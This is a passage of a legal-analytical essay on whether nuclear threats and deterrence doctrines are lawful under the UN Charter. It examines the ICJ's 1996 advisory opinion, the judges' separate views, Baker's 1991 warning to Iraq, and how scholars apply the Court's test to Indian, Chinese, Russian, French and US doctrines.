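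A court can also reject a complaint without deciding whether a threat was made. In March 2016 the International Court of Justice refused to hear Nicaragua's claim that Colombia had threatened force against it in the Caribbean, because it found that the two countries had no dispute about such threats when Nicaragua filed the case. A government that plays down an incident at the time, perhaps to keep the peace, may therefore lose the chance to sue over it.

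Albania and Guyana each won a declaration but no compensation. A declaration can still be valuable when the same judgment settles a maritime boundary, as it did for Guyana. It would do less for a state facing a continuing threat, and none of these cases concerned a threat that a government had maintained for years as part of its ordinary defence policy.

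## What states argued and what the Court held in 1996

The closest thing to a ruling on nuclear threats is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996. The General Assembly requested it in resolution 49/75 K, adopted on 15 December 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The World Health Organization had asked the Court in 1993 only whether a state would break the law by using nuclear weapons in war, and the Court declined to answer because it found it lacked jurisdiction. The Assembly asked about "the threat or use" of the weapons, which brought deterrence before the Court.

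Twenty-eight states sent written statements and 22 spoke at the hearings, which ran from 30 October to 15 November 1995. In all, 33 states took part. Britain, France, Russia and the United States sent statements and also spoke at the hearings, but China did not take part. Japan's delegation included the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought a councillor from Rongelap Atoll.

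Several governments did not want the Court to give an opinion. The United States called the question "vague and abstract" and warned that an answer might undermine progress on disarmament. Britain, France, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands raised similar objections. The judges replied that they were allowed to advise on abstract legal questions and could not tell whether their advice would help or harm negotiations. They also cautioned that agreeing to answer did not guarantee that they could answer completely.

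The wording of the question also caused trouble. The English text asked whether nuclear threats or use are permitted "in any circumstance". One could read the French version, *en toute circonstance*, as asking whether they are permitted in every circumstance, to which the answer is plainly no. Some states also objected to the word "permitted", arguing that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. The Court put both points aside. It noted that the nuclear-armed states before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law limited what they could do.

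### Arguments for deterrence

Russia, Britain and the United States each told the Court that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. They disagreed with their opponents about when, if ever, this law permits the use of such weapons.

The states that relied on deterrence argued mainly from self-defence. They said they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against an armed attack on their vital security interests. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 was among their opponents' best evidence. The states relying on deterrence shrewdly replied that no such attack had occurred, so the fact that nobody had used the weapons did not show that governments thought the law forbade using them.

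They also relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argued that by accepting five states' possession of nuclear weapons, the treaty recognises that those states might lawfully use them in some circumstances. The American judge Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, quotes Britain's representative as saying that the treaty's "entire structure" presupposes this. The same states pointed to their pledges not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. They argued that because the pledges had exceptions, everyone must have assumed that some nuclear use was lawful.

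The treaty supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. It is good evidence that its parties had not already agreed on a complete ban, but it does not establish whether any particular threat is lawful. It deals with who may have the weapons and, as Schwebel himself acknowledges, neither authorises nor prohibits using them or threatening to. Article VI also commits the parties to negotiate on disarmament, so other states may have tolerated the five arsenals only for the time being.

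Britain's attorney-general, Sir Nicholas Lyell, responded to critics who called any nuclear response disproportionate. He argued that proportionality should be measured against the danger to the victim, which could include the destruction of the state. If a sufficiently heavy attack deprived the victim of its only effective defence, he said, the law would be "an aggressor's charter". Britain's written statement added that not every nuclear strike would kill large numbers of civilians, giving the examples of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area.

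In *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, Burroughs (2024), an analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, writes that American counsel told the judges they could not separate the policy of deterrence from the legality of using "the means of deterrence". Counsel was presumably warning that a ruling against nuclear use would also undermine deterrence. The argument helps the other side just as much, because if deterrence depends on the legality of using the weapons, a government cannot defend it as a harmless policy separate from their use.

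### Arguments against it

The Court reported that some states, which it did not name, argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force. The argument has some plausibility, since governments that spend heavily on missiles and keep them ready to launch want others to notice. But possession alone lacks most of what lawyers look for in a threat. It involves no demand and no specific target, and a state could own nuclear weapons while promising never to use them first. Anyone making the argument must also explain why so many non-nuclear states joined a treaty that lets five others keep such arsenals.

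The remaining arguments were against the use of nuclear weapons, and they apply to threats only if threatening an unlawful act is itself unlawful. Several states argued that a nuclear exchange was so likely to escalate that no nuclear response could be proportionate. Others said that blast, heat and radiation harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. New Zealand told the Court that humanitarian law is not limited to the weapons of an earlier time. Nauru, in a statement for the World Health Organization's case, argued that the law of neutrality covers damage that crosses into a neutral country, which would include fallout.

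These states also claimed that a customary ban had developed since 1945. They cited the long record of non-use and a series of General Assembly resolutions that began in 1961. The first resolution, which called the use of nuclear weapons a direct violation of the Charter, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The states argued that the negative votes did not matter, because the resolutions only applied existing rules on warfare to a new weapon. They saw the treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, Latin America and other places as steps towards a complete prohibition.

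### The test for threats

The Court considered the Charter first, and held in paragraph 42 of its opinion that the rule of proportionality may not by itself exclude nuclear weapons from self-defence in all circumstances. It declined to measure the risk of escalation or to ask whether small, accurate weapons could limit it, but told governments to keep that risk in mind when judging whether a nuclear response would be proportionate. This leaves nuclear self-defence possible in principle, but its lawfulness would depend on the facts of a specific case, and the Court had no such case before it.

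Some states had claimed a right to use nuclear weapons in reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state at war uses to make its enemy stop breaking the rules. In paragraph 46 the Court did not decide whether such a right exists, saying only that proportionality would limit any such right.

The International Court of Justice set out its test in paragraph 47, where it considered a state that signals it has certain weapons to use against anyone who violates its territory or independence. The Court said that whether this signal is a "threat" under Article 2(4) depends on "various factors", which it did not list. It also said that if using force would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use that force is illegal as well. For example, a government acts illegally if it threatens to invade another state unless it is given a province, because the invasion would be aggression.

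To apply the test to a defensive threat, one first identifies the force the state has in mind and the event that would trigger it. One then asks whether the Charter would allow force on that occasion, and whether that much force would be necessary and proportionate. Under paragraph 78, a threat to use a weapon also violates humanitarian law if the envisaged use would. A threat to destroy cities over a border skirmish therefore fails, even though it is defensive.

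The Court held that a threat to use force is illegal if the force itself would be illegal, and that a declared readiness to use force can be lawful only if the force would conform to the Charter. It did not hold that every threat of lawful force is lawful, though lawyers sometimes read the opinion that way. Its remark that threat and use "stand together" naturally suggests that reading, but a later court could add a further condition, such as a ban on needlessly provocative threats, without contradicting the opinion.

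The Court said that no state, including those that defended deterrence, had suggested that it is lawful to threaten force that would be illegal to use. The nuclear powers conceded little by accepting this principle, since they maintained that some nuclear use would be lawful. But they could no longer argue that a threat to destroy cities is justified because it prevents war, even if carrying it out would be a crime. Under the 1996 test, the benefits of a threat cannot make up for the illegality of the act threatened.

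In paragraph 48 the Court addressed the argument about possession. It agreed that possessing nuclear weapons may justify an inference that a state is prepared to use them, and it observed that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it said that whether possession or deterrence is an illegal threat depends on the use of force envisaged. A threat breaches the Charter if the force would be directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or against the purposes of the UN. A threat of defensive force breaches it if that force would "necessarily" violate the principles of necessity and proportionality.

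The word "necessarily" helps nuclear-armed governments. Most of them describe only loosely when and how they would fire, and a loose description will usually cover some conceivable use that is proportionate. On a strict reading, such a posture passes the test in paragraph 48 even if most of the strikes it might involve would be illegal. But the judges also wrote of "the particular use of force envisaged", which suggests examining what a state actually plans. They did not say which approach they preferred, and they examined no state's war plans, targets or published doctrine.

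The Court gave little explanation for extending the test to humanitarian law. Burroughs, who supports the result, finds its basis unclear in the opinion and hard to find in treaties or earlier cases. The International Law Commission has written that some rules specifically prohibit threats, which makes the threat itself a wrongful act. This suggests that a threat may not be wrongful where no rule specifically prohibits it. Additional Protocol I of 1977 bans only certain threats, such as threats meant mainly to spread terror among civilians and threats that there will be no survivors. One could infer that other threats to break the laws of war are lawful. Burroughs prefers to see these bans as examples of a general principle, and asks whether anyone would accept a specific and credible threat of genocide because the Genocide Convention does not mention threats.

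His example is persuasive about what the law ought to be. Paragraph 78 rests mainly on the Court's authority as a statement of what the law was in 1996, though the phrase "for whatever reason" in paragraph 47 gives it some support. No judge voted against the operative holding that a nuclear threat should be compatible with humanitarian law.

The Court did not consider what the Security Council might authorise under its enforcement powers, or a state's use or threatened use of nuclear weapons inside its own borders.

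### Deterrence as evidence about custom

After setting out the Charter rules, the Court looked for a rule against nuclear weapons as such. It held that states need no specific permission to use a weapon, and that using one is illegal as such only if a rule prohibits it, as treaties do for biological and chemical weapons. It found that the treaties on poison did not cover nuclear weapons, because the member states had never applied them that way. The Court thought that treaties on testing, possession and deployment might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

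That left customary law, which depends on both how states behave and what they believe the law to be, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years, so their behaviour was consistent with a ban. States disagreed about whether they had refrained because they believed the law required it, and the practice of deterrence became important to that dispute.

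The Court wrote in paragraph 67 that it did not intend to pronounce on the "policy of deterrence", but noted that a number of states had followed this policy for most of the Cold War and still did. States were also deeply divided over whether their long non-use of nuclear weapons reflected a belief that the law forbade using them. The Court therefore could not find the *opinio juris* that a ban required. The General Assembly's resolutions did not establish it either, since many states had voted against several of them or abstained.

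In paragraph 73 the judges described the yearly votes as a sign that a very large part of the international community wanted a specific ban. They concluded that "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" hampered the growth of a customary rule. They were treating deterrence as a practice that existed and had effects, regardless of who was in the right.

The Court's finding is defensible within its limits. If a substantial group of states openly prepares to use a weapon and says it may lawfully do so, it is hard to claim that states generally believe using it is always illegal. The finding does not imply approval of those states. A court could likewise find that no customary rule bans tariffs, since many governments impose them, without calling tariffs wise or fair.

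If some deterrent postures are illegal threats under paragraph 47, then on the Court's reasoning the states that maintain them are helping to prevent a stricter rule by breaking an existing one. The Court could have avoided this problem by first asking whether the practice was lawful, but then it would have had to judge actual postures, which it had just declined to do.

### Humanitarian law and the survival of the state

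Although no rule specifically banned nuclear weapons, the general rules of war still applied to them. These rules forbid states to attack civilians, use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. In paragraph 95 the Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules, but it thought it lacked the material to say with certainty that every use would break them.

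The Court was equally unwilling to accept the opposite view. It said the states that defended limited strikes had not explained exactly what circumstances would justify one, or whether a small strike would lead to a large one. Britain had described attacks on warships and on troops in thinly populated areas, but the judges wanted to know what circumstances would make such a strike legitimate and what would happen next.

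In paragraph 96 the Court considered every state's fundamental right to survival, and hence to self-defence when its survival is at stake. It said it could not ignore the policy of deterrence, to which "an appreciable section of the international community" had adhered for many years, and it noted the reservations that nuclear powers had attached to their pledges not to use nuclear weapons. It therefore concluded in paragraph 97 that it could not say whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence in which its very survival is at stake.

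In the Court's discussion of custom, deterrence helped to explain why no new prohibition had formed. It had a larger role in paragraph 96, where the prohibitions already existed, since the Court had called the basic rules of humanitarian law binding on all states and "intransgressible". A practice can soften such rules only if states generally accept it as a lawful exception, and the judges had found no such acceptance. They might have reached the same uncertainty from the lack of facts alone, but they listed deterrence among their reasons and never justified the weight this gave it.

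Paragraph 97 mentions only the use of nuclear weapons, but the Court's final answer to the General Assembly extends the uncertainty to threats. This follows from the test, because if one cannot tell whether firing a weapon would be lawful, one also cannot tell whether threatening to fire it is. Deterrence is mostly a threat to use nuclear weapons in extreme cases, so the case the Court left open is the one that matters most to governments that have them.

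### How the judges voted

Paragraph 105 sets out the Court's formal conclusions, on each of which the fourteen judges voted separately.

| Part | Conclusion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Court will answer the Assembly's request | 13 to 1 |
| 2A | No treaty or customary rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2B | No treaty or customary rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such | 11 to 3 |
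| 2C | A nuclear threat or use that is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
| 2D | A nuclear threat or use should also be compatible with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2E | It would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote |
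| 2F | States must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion | Unanimous |

Part 2C is close to a tautology, since it declares unlawful whatever the Charter does not allow. It is still valuable because the judges who voted for it had to accept that a nuclear threat can violate Article 2(4) and that calling the threat deterrence does not exempt it.

Shigeru Oda of Japan cast the only vote against answering the request. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion and the judges' individual statements, he thought the request was politically motivated and saw no real need for an opinion. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma voted against part 2B. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Shahabuddeen accepts that no rule bans nuclear weapons "as such"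 but objects that the wording suggests nothing at all prohibits their use.

The judges had to vote on the two sentences of part 2E together, so those who disliked either one had to reject both. The tie was therefore not an even split between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Algerian president of the Court, voted in favour and then broke the tie with his casting vote. The other six votes in favour came from Raymond Ranjeva, Géza Herczegh, Shi Jiuyong, Carl-August Fleischhauer, Vladlen Vereshchetin and Luigi Ferrari Bravo. Schwebel, Oda, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma, Gilbert Guillaume of France and Rosalyn Higgins of Britain voted against.

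The seven dissenters had little in common. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, a scholarly account of the case, calls the narrow majority misleading because three of them voted against the holding for lacking a categorical prohibition. This is clearly true of Weeramantry and Koroma. Shahabuddeen, at least according to the United Nations summary, made the more limited complaint that the Court could and should have given a definite answer "one way or another".

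The judges disagreed mainly about the exception, and much less about the first sentence. Seven voted that nuclear use would generally break the law of armed conflict. Koroma agreed except for the word "generally", which he found too weak, and Weeramantry held that nuclear use would always break the law. At least nine of the fourteen therefore thought it generally or always illegal. A tenth, Schwebel, called the sentence imprecise but "not unreasonable".

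### Schwebel and the warning to Iraq

Schwebel called the second sentence of part 2E "astounding". He wrote that the Court had discovered it had no opinion on the most important question about force in modern times, and that it would have done better to issue no advisory opinion at all. He thought the law did supply an answer, and that some nuclear threats and strikes were lawful.

He argued that nuclear attacks on cities that might kill many millions could not be lawful. A nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch its own nuclear missiles might well be lawful, because it would kill few civilians directly and prevent far greater destruction. He placed a nuclear strike on an army in a desert between these two cases and said its lawfulness would depend on the circumstances.

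He considered it obvious that deterrence involves a threat, since without one "deterrence would not deter". Five of the world's major powers had openly maintained this threat for decades with their allies' support, and other states had accommodated it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He conceded that such reluctant acquiescence does not create a rule that nuclear threats are legal, but argued that it was enough to prevent a rule that they are always illegal.

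His main example came from the Gulf War. Iraq had invaded and annexed Kuwait, and the Security Council had authorised "all necessary means" to liberate it. Iraq had earlier used poison gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens, and the American general Norman Schwarzkopf feared it would also use gas against coalition soldiers massed in front of its defences.

On 9 January 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. According to Baker's memoir, which Schwebel quotes at length, Baker warned that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, the American people would demand vengeance and the United States had the means to exact it. In that case, he said, the United States would also set out to remove the Iraqi regime. He added, "That is not a threat, it is a promise". The distinction makes no difference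 in law, since Brownlie defines a threat as a promise of force. Aziz refused to take a letter from President Bush to Saddam Hussein because he considered it "a letter of threat".

Aziz later said that Baker did not specify what kind of response he meant. Baker wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that it might include tactical nuclear weapons. This impression was false, because Bush had decided in December that American forces would not answer a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Baker saw no reason to tell the Iraqis.

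Iraq had prepared for such an attack. Its officials later admitted to Rolf Ekeus, the chief UN weapons inspector, that in December 1990 they had loaded biological agents into roughly 200 bombs and missile warheads and sent them to air bases and a missile site. Iraq never used these weapons, and there was no confirmed use of chemical weapons either. Aziz told Ekeus that the Iraqi leadership had held back because it understood Baker to mean nuclear retaliation.

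Ekeus told a US Senate subcommittee in March 1996 that one should be very careful about "buying" Aziz's story, because it might be his way of explaining why Iraq had lost, and he called the question open. Schwebel printed this testimony in full and still described the threat as "apparently successful". His evidence shows only that Iraq had the weapons, received a warning and did not use them. Baker had also threatened to overthrow the regime, which might have been enough to deter Iraq without any nuclear hint, and he claimed only that the ambiguity must have been "part of the reason".

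Even proof that the warning worked would not settle whether it was lawful. Schwebel considered it eminently lawful because it protected a UN-backed operation from outlawed weapons and so upheld the principles of the Charter. The 1996 test instead requires examining the force threatened. According to Aziz, the Iraqis expected perhaps a nuclear strike on Baghdad, and Schwebel himself thought that large-scale nuclear attacks on cities could not be lawful. A small strike on troops in the desert might have met the test. Baker had carefully avoided saying which he meant, and the Court gave no guidance on how to assess a threat that does not specify the force to be used.

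A judge could handle this by asking what the target reasonably understood, as the tribunal did with Suriname's order to the oil rig. A government would then have to justify the most extreme use of force it hinted at. This would be fair to the state that receives the hint, but much of the ambiguity that nuclear deterrence relies on would be unlawful.

Schwebel also argued that if Iraq had used chemical or biological weapons first, a proportionate nuclear reprisal to deter further attacks would have been lawful, even if the law otherwise banned nuclear weapons. The Court had declined to rule on such reprisals. It had also left aside operations under the Security Council's enforcement powers, the category that best fits the campaign against Iraq. His example contradicts the opinion less than he suggested, because it falls mostly within areas the opinion does not cover.

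It does cast doubt on Cormier and Hood's statement that no state has threatened to use nuclear weapons in an operation the Council had approved. They are right if only explicit threats count, but a threat can be implied, and Baker intended his listener to infer one.

### Shi, Weeramantry and Koroma

Judge Shi of China voted for every part of the opinion but objected to the role of deterrence in it. In *Declaration of Judge Shi*, Shi (1996) describes deterrence as an instrument of policy that certain states use in their relations with others, and argues that it has no significance for the formation of a customary rule. He writes that the law should regulate deterrence, "not vice versa", and warns that a court that adjusts the law to fit the policy would be taking sides in international politics.

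Shi also disputed the phrase "appreciable section of the international community". He argued that these states, a few nuclear powers and the allies under their protection, were important but by no means a large proportion of the more than 185 states in the world, and that the law treats all states as equals. Schwebel had cited the same group's military and economic power and its large share of the world's population as reasons to take its practice seriously. Shi thought that a court should not take material power into account at all.

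Shi is right that a policy does not become lawful because powerful governments follow it. But he goes too far in denying that such a policy has any bearing on customary law, because a judge looking for a general practice cannot leave out the states that have nuclear weapons. His objection is strongest against paragraph 96, where the Court cited deterrence as a reason to doubt whether existing rules apply in an extreme case.

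Ferrari Bravo, the Italian judge, took a similar view of deterrence but argued from history. According to the United Nations summary, he traced a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons to the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946. The Cold War and the theory of deterrence then stopped this commitment from developing into an effective prohibition. He thought the bare prohibition had survived and made it harder for nuclear powers to justify their policies. The 1946 resolution is weak support for this argument, since it only set up a commission to make proposals.

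Judge Weeramantry, from Sri Lanka, held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* discusses the weapons' nature and effects at length. He argued from those effects that nuclear weapons violate the ban on unnecessary suffering, the rules protecting civilians and neutral states, and the old rule against poison, which he thought plainly covered radiation. He also made the philosophical argument that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting the destruction of the civilisation to which it belongs, and wrote that such a rule might suit a suicide club but not international law.

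This argument is strong against all-out nuclear war, but it does not apply to Schwebel's depth charge, which would not end a civilisation unless it set off a larger exchange. To cover that case, Weeramantry must therefore argue either that any nuclear use is likely to escalate, which the Court declined to assess, or that radiation makes every nuclear weapon a poisoned weapon, which the Court rejected.

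*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* calls the finding on survival "unsustainable on the basis of existing international law" and at odds with the material before the Court. Koroma, the Sierra Leonean judge, complained that the General Assembly had asked whether a weapon was lawful and received an answer about the survival of states. He also warned that if a threat to a state's survival might excuse the use of nuclear weapons, the government that wants to use them will decide whether its survival is at stake. The same danger applies to threats, because a government can announce in peacetime that it regards almost any serious defeat as a matter of survival, and so bring its warnings within the exception before there is any attack to judge them by.

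### Higgins and the refusal to answer

A *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") is a court's finding that the law provides no answer. Schwebel pointed out that the drafters of the Court's statute had wanted to prevent such findings, and had allowed judges to draw on general principles of law when treaties and custom provide no answer.

Higgins criticized the reasoning in both halves of part 2E. According to the United Nations summary, she thought the Court had not applied humanitarian law systematically and transparently, so a reader could not see how it had concluded that nuclear use would "generally" be illegal. She also thought that the meaning of that conclusion was unclear, and that the refusal to decide the extreme case was unnecessary and wrong in law. Her criticism is the hardest for the majority to answer because it does not depend on any view about whether nuclear weapons should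 be legal. The Court named the rules of war and described the weapon, but it never worked through whether any particular kind of strike would comply.

Vereshchetin, the Russian judge, defended the majority. He argued that a court has to find an answer when it settles a dispute, but when it advises on the state of the law, it should report any gap and not try to fill it. Fleischhauer, the German judge, also voted with the majority, but he thought the Court should have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state facing an attack that threatened its existence. This would have reconciled humanitarian law with self-defence, which he saw as principles of equal rank. Proportionality and the other conditions of self-defence would still apply, so the margin for a lawful threat would be extremely narrow.

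The judges disagreed about the effect of leaving open the extreme case, in which a state's survival is at stake. Guillaume reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in that case, states remain free to act as they see fit, so the Court had implicitly recognised that deterrence is legal. Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the paragraph, insisted that nobody should read it as opening the way to recognising the threat or use of nuclear weapons as lawful. In his view, humanitarian law still binds a state whose survival is at stake.

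Bedjaoui has the better reading. Guillaume's argument depends on the principle that states may do whatever no rule forbids, and the Court had found it unnecessary to decide the case on that principle. Guillaume had also voted for parts 2C and 2D, which subject every nuclear threat to the Charter and to humanitarian law and make no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. A government that relies on this extreme case can truthfully say that the Court did not condemn it, but must still show that the threatened strike would satisfy those rules.

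## Whether standing nuclear doctrines pass the Court's test

In 1996 the International Court of Justice explained how to judge a nuclear threat, but it did not apply its test to any government's doctrine. Legal scholars have since tried to apply it. Some conclude that most doctrines are not threats in the Charter's sense, while others conclude that all of them are illegal threats.

### The elements of an unlawful threat

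Cormier and Hood first ask whether a government has communicated to a specific state a credible promise, express or implied, to use nuclear force. If it has, the threat is unlawful unless the promised force would be lawful. For nuclear weapons, lawful force has in practice meant self-defence.

On one view, a threat is credible if the state is able to carry it out and has shown some intention to do so. The state's past behaviour and the level of public support for the threat are evidence of intention. Nuclear doctrines meet this standard easily, since a government that publishes one has the weapons and wants others to believe the doctrine.

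Roscini, as quoted by Smith, defines an unlawful threat as a promise of "a future and unlawful use of armed force against another state" whose fulfilment depends on the threatener's will. Under this definition, a critic would presumably have to show that the promised force is unlawful. By contrast, Francis Grimal holds in *Threats of Force* (2014) that a state threatening another begins "in a position of unlawfulness" and has to show that the force would be legal. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when a doctrine is too vague for anyone to tell what force the state is promising.

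Scholars also disagree about whether a threat must come with a demand. *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (2024), an earlier article by Hood and Cormier, lists Roscini among those who think it need not. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg agree in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (2021), and give the example of a state that simply announces it will launch a nuclear weapon at another. The dispute has little effect on deterrence, which always carries the demand that the other side not attack.

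A more serious disagreement concerns proportionality. In *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense under International Law* (2011), James Green and Grimal start from the rules on using force but relax them for threats. By Smith's account, they would ask whether other states accept that a threat meets a genuine defensive need, and whether it exceeds what is needed to deter the aggressor. They would not measure the force threatened, because nobody can calculate how much force would be proportionate to an attack that has not happened. On their view, a state under conventional attack could lawfully threaten a nuclear strike if nothing else would reasonably deter the attacker, even though the strike itself would be disproportionate.

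This is hard to square with the 1996 opinion, under which the legality of a threat depends on the force envisaged, and *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* rejects it for that reason. The calculation is uncertain, as Green and Grimal say, but a judge does not need to know the exact limit to see that destroying a capital city in response to the sinking of a patrol boat would exceed it.

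Green and Grimal are stricter about timing. They accept a defensive threat made in response to an armed attack, a lesser use of force or a threat of imminent armed attack, and sometimes to a threat of imminent lesser force. They reject defensive threats against dangers that are not imminent. Applied strictly, this would rule out a doctrine that a government maintains through decades of peace. Cormier and Hood avoid this result by accepting a peacetime threat if the government makes clear that it would fire only if an attack occurred. Their approach is more sensible, because a warning issued before anyone has decided to attack is less dangerous than one issued in the middle of a crisis.

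### Retaliation only after a nuclear attack

Governments word their doctrines differently and revise them, so any legal verdict applies only to the version in force on a particular date. The mildest common posture is to threaten nuclear retaliation only for a nuclear attack. Cormier and Hood cite China's 2015 military strategy as an example. In its official 2003 doctrine, India promises that its retaliation for a nuclear strike on Indian territory, or on Indian forces anywhere, will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".

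Both texts contain a credible public promise to use nuclear weapons, but neither names a target. Cormier and Hood argue that a doctrine that names no target usually falls outside Article 2(4). They make an exception for a policy that a government developed because of concerns about a specific state. Isha Jain and Bhavesh Seth argue in a 2019 study that India's doctrine exists to deter Pakistan, citing statements by the two foreign ministries and the long low-level conflict between the countries.

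If that is right, India's doctrine is a threat and has to qualify as self-defence. A nuclear strike would almost certainly be an armed attack, which would trigger the right of self-defence. Whether retaliation would be necessary depends on what the attacker could do next. If Pakistan had more missiles ready, destroying them might prevent another strike. If it had none left, or had stopped fighting, a nuclear reply would only punish it, which Article 51 does not allow.

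Jain and Seth conclude that the doctrine fails on proportionality. It sets retaliation by the "unacceptable damage" the enemy should suffer, whereas proportionality depends on how much force would end the attack. If Pakistan used one small nuclear weapon against an Indian tank column that had crossed the border, the doctrine would call for massive retaliation, just as it would if Pakistan destroyed Delhi. The Court condemned defensive threats that would "necessarily" be disproportionate, and a promise to answer every nuclear strike massively comes close to that description.

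India could largely fix this by promising to use only the force needed to stop further nuclear attacks. That force could still be devastating, so Pakistan might still be deterred. But India would give up the certainty of massive retaliation, which is presumably why its doctrine includes the word "massive".

### First use against an invasion

Some states threaten to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war. Cormier and Hood, citing Jain and Seth, describe this as Russia's policy for conventional attacks it could not answer with conventional weapons. First use is different from aggression, because an invasion is an armed attack and Article 51 does not limit the defender to the kind of weapon the invader chose.

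The condition that conventional weapons have proved inadequate matters to the legal case because it makes the nuclear strike look necessary. President Putin's warning to outside powers on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 contained no such condition. Cormier and Hood read it as a threat to answer any direct attack on Russia with nuclear weapons, and consider it unlawful partly because most armed attacks could be repelled without them.

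The attack must also be serious enough to permit self-defence. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, so a minor raid would not justify even conventional force in response. They note that the United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as potentially enough. Even on the American view, a nuclear reply to a minor raid would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

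Burroughs doubts that first use could satisfy these conditions in many circumstances, or perhaps in any. Defensive force must be reasonably related to the attack and to a lawful goal, such as expelling the invader's troops. A nuclear strike also risks escalation. A low-yield strike on armoured divisions in an empty region might meet this standard. A strike on the invader's cities would not directly expel any troops, so the defender would have to argue that it would frighten the enemy government into withdrawing. That argument sets no limit on the destruction, since a government can always claim that more destruction would be more frightening.

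The legal case for this posture also depends on the state making the threat being the victim. A state that started the war has no right of self-defence against the country it invaded or against allies who lawfully come to that country's aid. It cannot gain that right by annexing territory and calling the owner's attempt to recover it an invasion. The same wording in a doctrine can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who started the war.

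### Nuclear use for "vital interests"

French policy, as Jain and Seth describe it, contemplates using nuclear weapons against any attack that threatens France's "vital interests". The phrase covers far more than territory. A government could regard a shipping route or its oil supply as vital, and another state could damage either without an armed attack. If the doctrine requires an attack, it excludes a trade embargo, but what counts as an attack is still debatable. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, for example, would count a cyber operation that disabled a state's nuclear command system as an attack, even if it caused no physical damage.

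The formula also does not specify how much force would follow. It could cover both a lawful strike on an invading fleet and an unlawful strike on a city, so there is no single threatened use whose proportionality can be judged.

Cormier and Hood suggest three ways to deal with this problem when a government makes a vague threat during a war. A lawyer could assume that the government means to act lawfully, assume that it does not unless it says it does, or treat the statement as too general for the law to assess. They find the last option unsatisfactory for a threat against a specific enemy in an active conflict. The Court's word "necessarily" favours giving the government the benefit of the doubt, while Grimal's presumption would require it to explain itself.

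If vague doctrines get the benefit of the doubt, a government improves its legal position by saying less. India, which stated what it would retaliate for and how, would then have a weaker case than a state that reserved the right to do almost anything for unspecified reasons. This incentive is perverse, because an adversary is more likely to cross a threshold by mistake if nobody has described it. It seems fairer to expect the state making the threat to say that it would use nuclear weapons only within the limits of self-defence. But governments could easily say this without changing their war plans, so the statement should count for little if their known targets and exercises contradict it.

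### Whether a threat needs a named target

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg give the fullest defence of the view that general deterrence falls outside Article 2(4). They argue that a threat must be directed at another state, and that a state that maintains a nuclear deterrent "against States in general" communicates a threat to none in particular. They acknowledge that some governments consider even possession an implicit threat, but nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect reject this view, so the necessary consensus is missing.

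This argument is partly right, since merely having weapons should not count as a threat. But a published doctrine also contains a message. A landowner who puts up a sign saying he will shoot trespassers threatens everyone who reads it and might cross his field, even though the sign names nobody. It would be odd if removing a neighbour's name from such a sign made an unlawful threat lawful.

The audience for a nuclear doctrine is also much smaller than "states in general" implies. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a promise to retaliate for nuclear attacks concerns at most eight others, several of which are friends or allies of the state making it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, refers to deterring attacks "from a range of adversaries". *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* treats this as a warning to all nuclear-armed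 states, not to any specific one. But the policy can work only if each adversary understands that the warning applies to it.

Lawyers do not apply the requirement consistently either. When Putin warned "any potential aggressor", Cormier and Hood used the context to identify NATO's members as the target. Jain and Seth did the same with India and Pakistan. They also quote China as promising "unendurable damage to the opponent", which is hard to distinguish from India's "unacceptable damage". If India's doctrine is illegal and China's is not, it is only because China's opponent is harder to identify. Burroughs accepts that references to vital interests are vague, but he considers a declared readiness to answer a nuclear attack in kind "focused and credible".

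If these doctrines counted as threats, each would have to pass the self-defence test, just as a small country's warning to a named neighbour that it will resist an invasion must. Deterrence would not become illegal in itself, and a limited, defensive doctrine would probably pass. The requirement of a named target mainly helps governments whose doctrines would fail, and to that extent it is a loophole.

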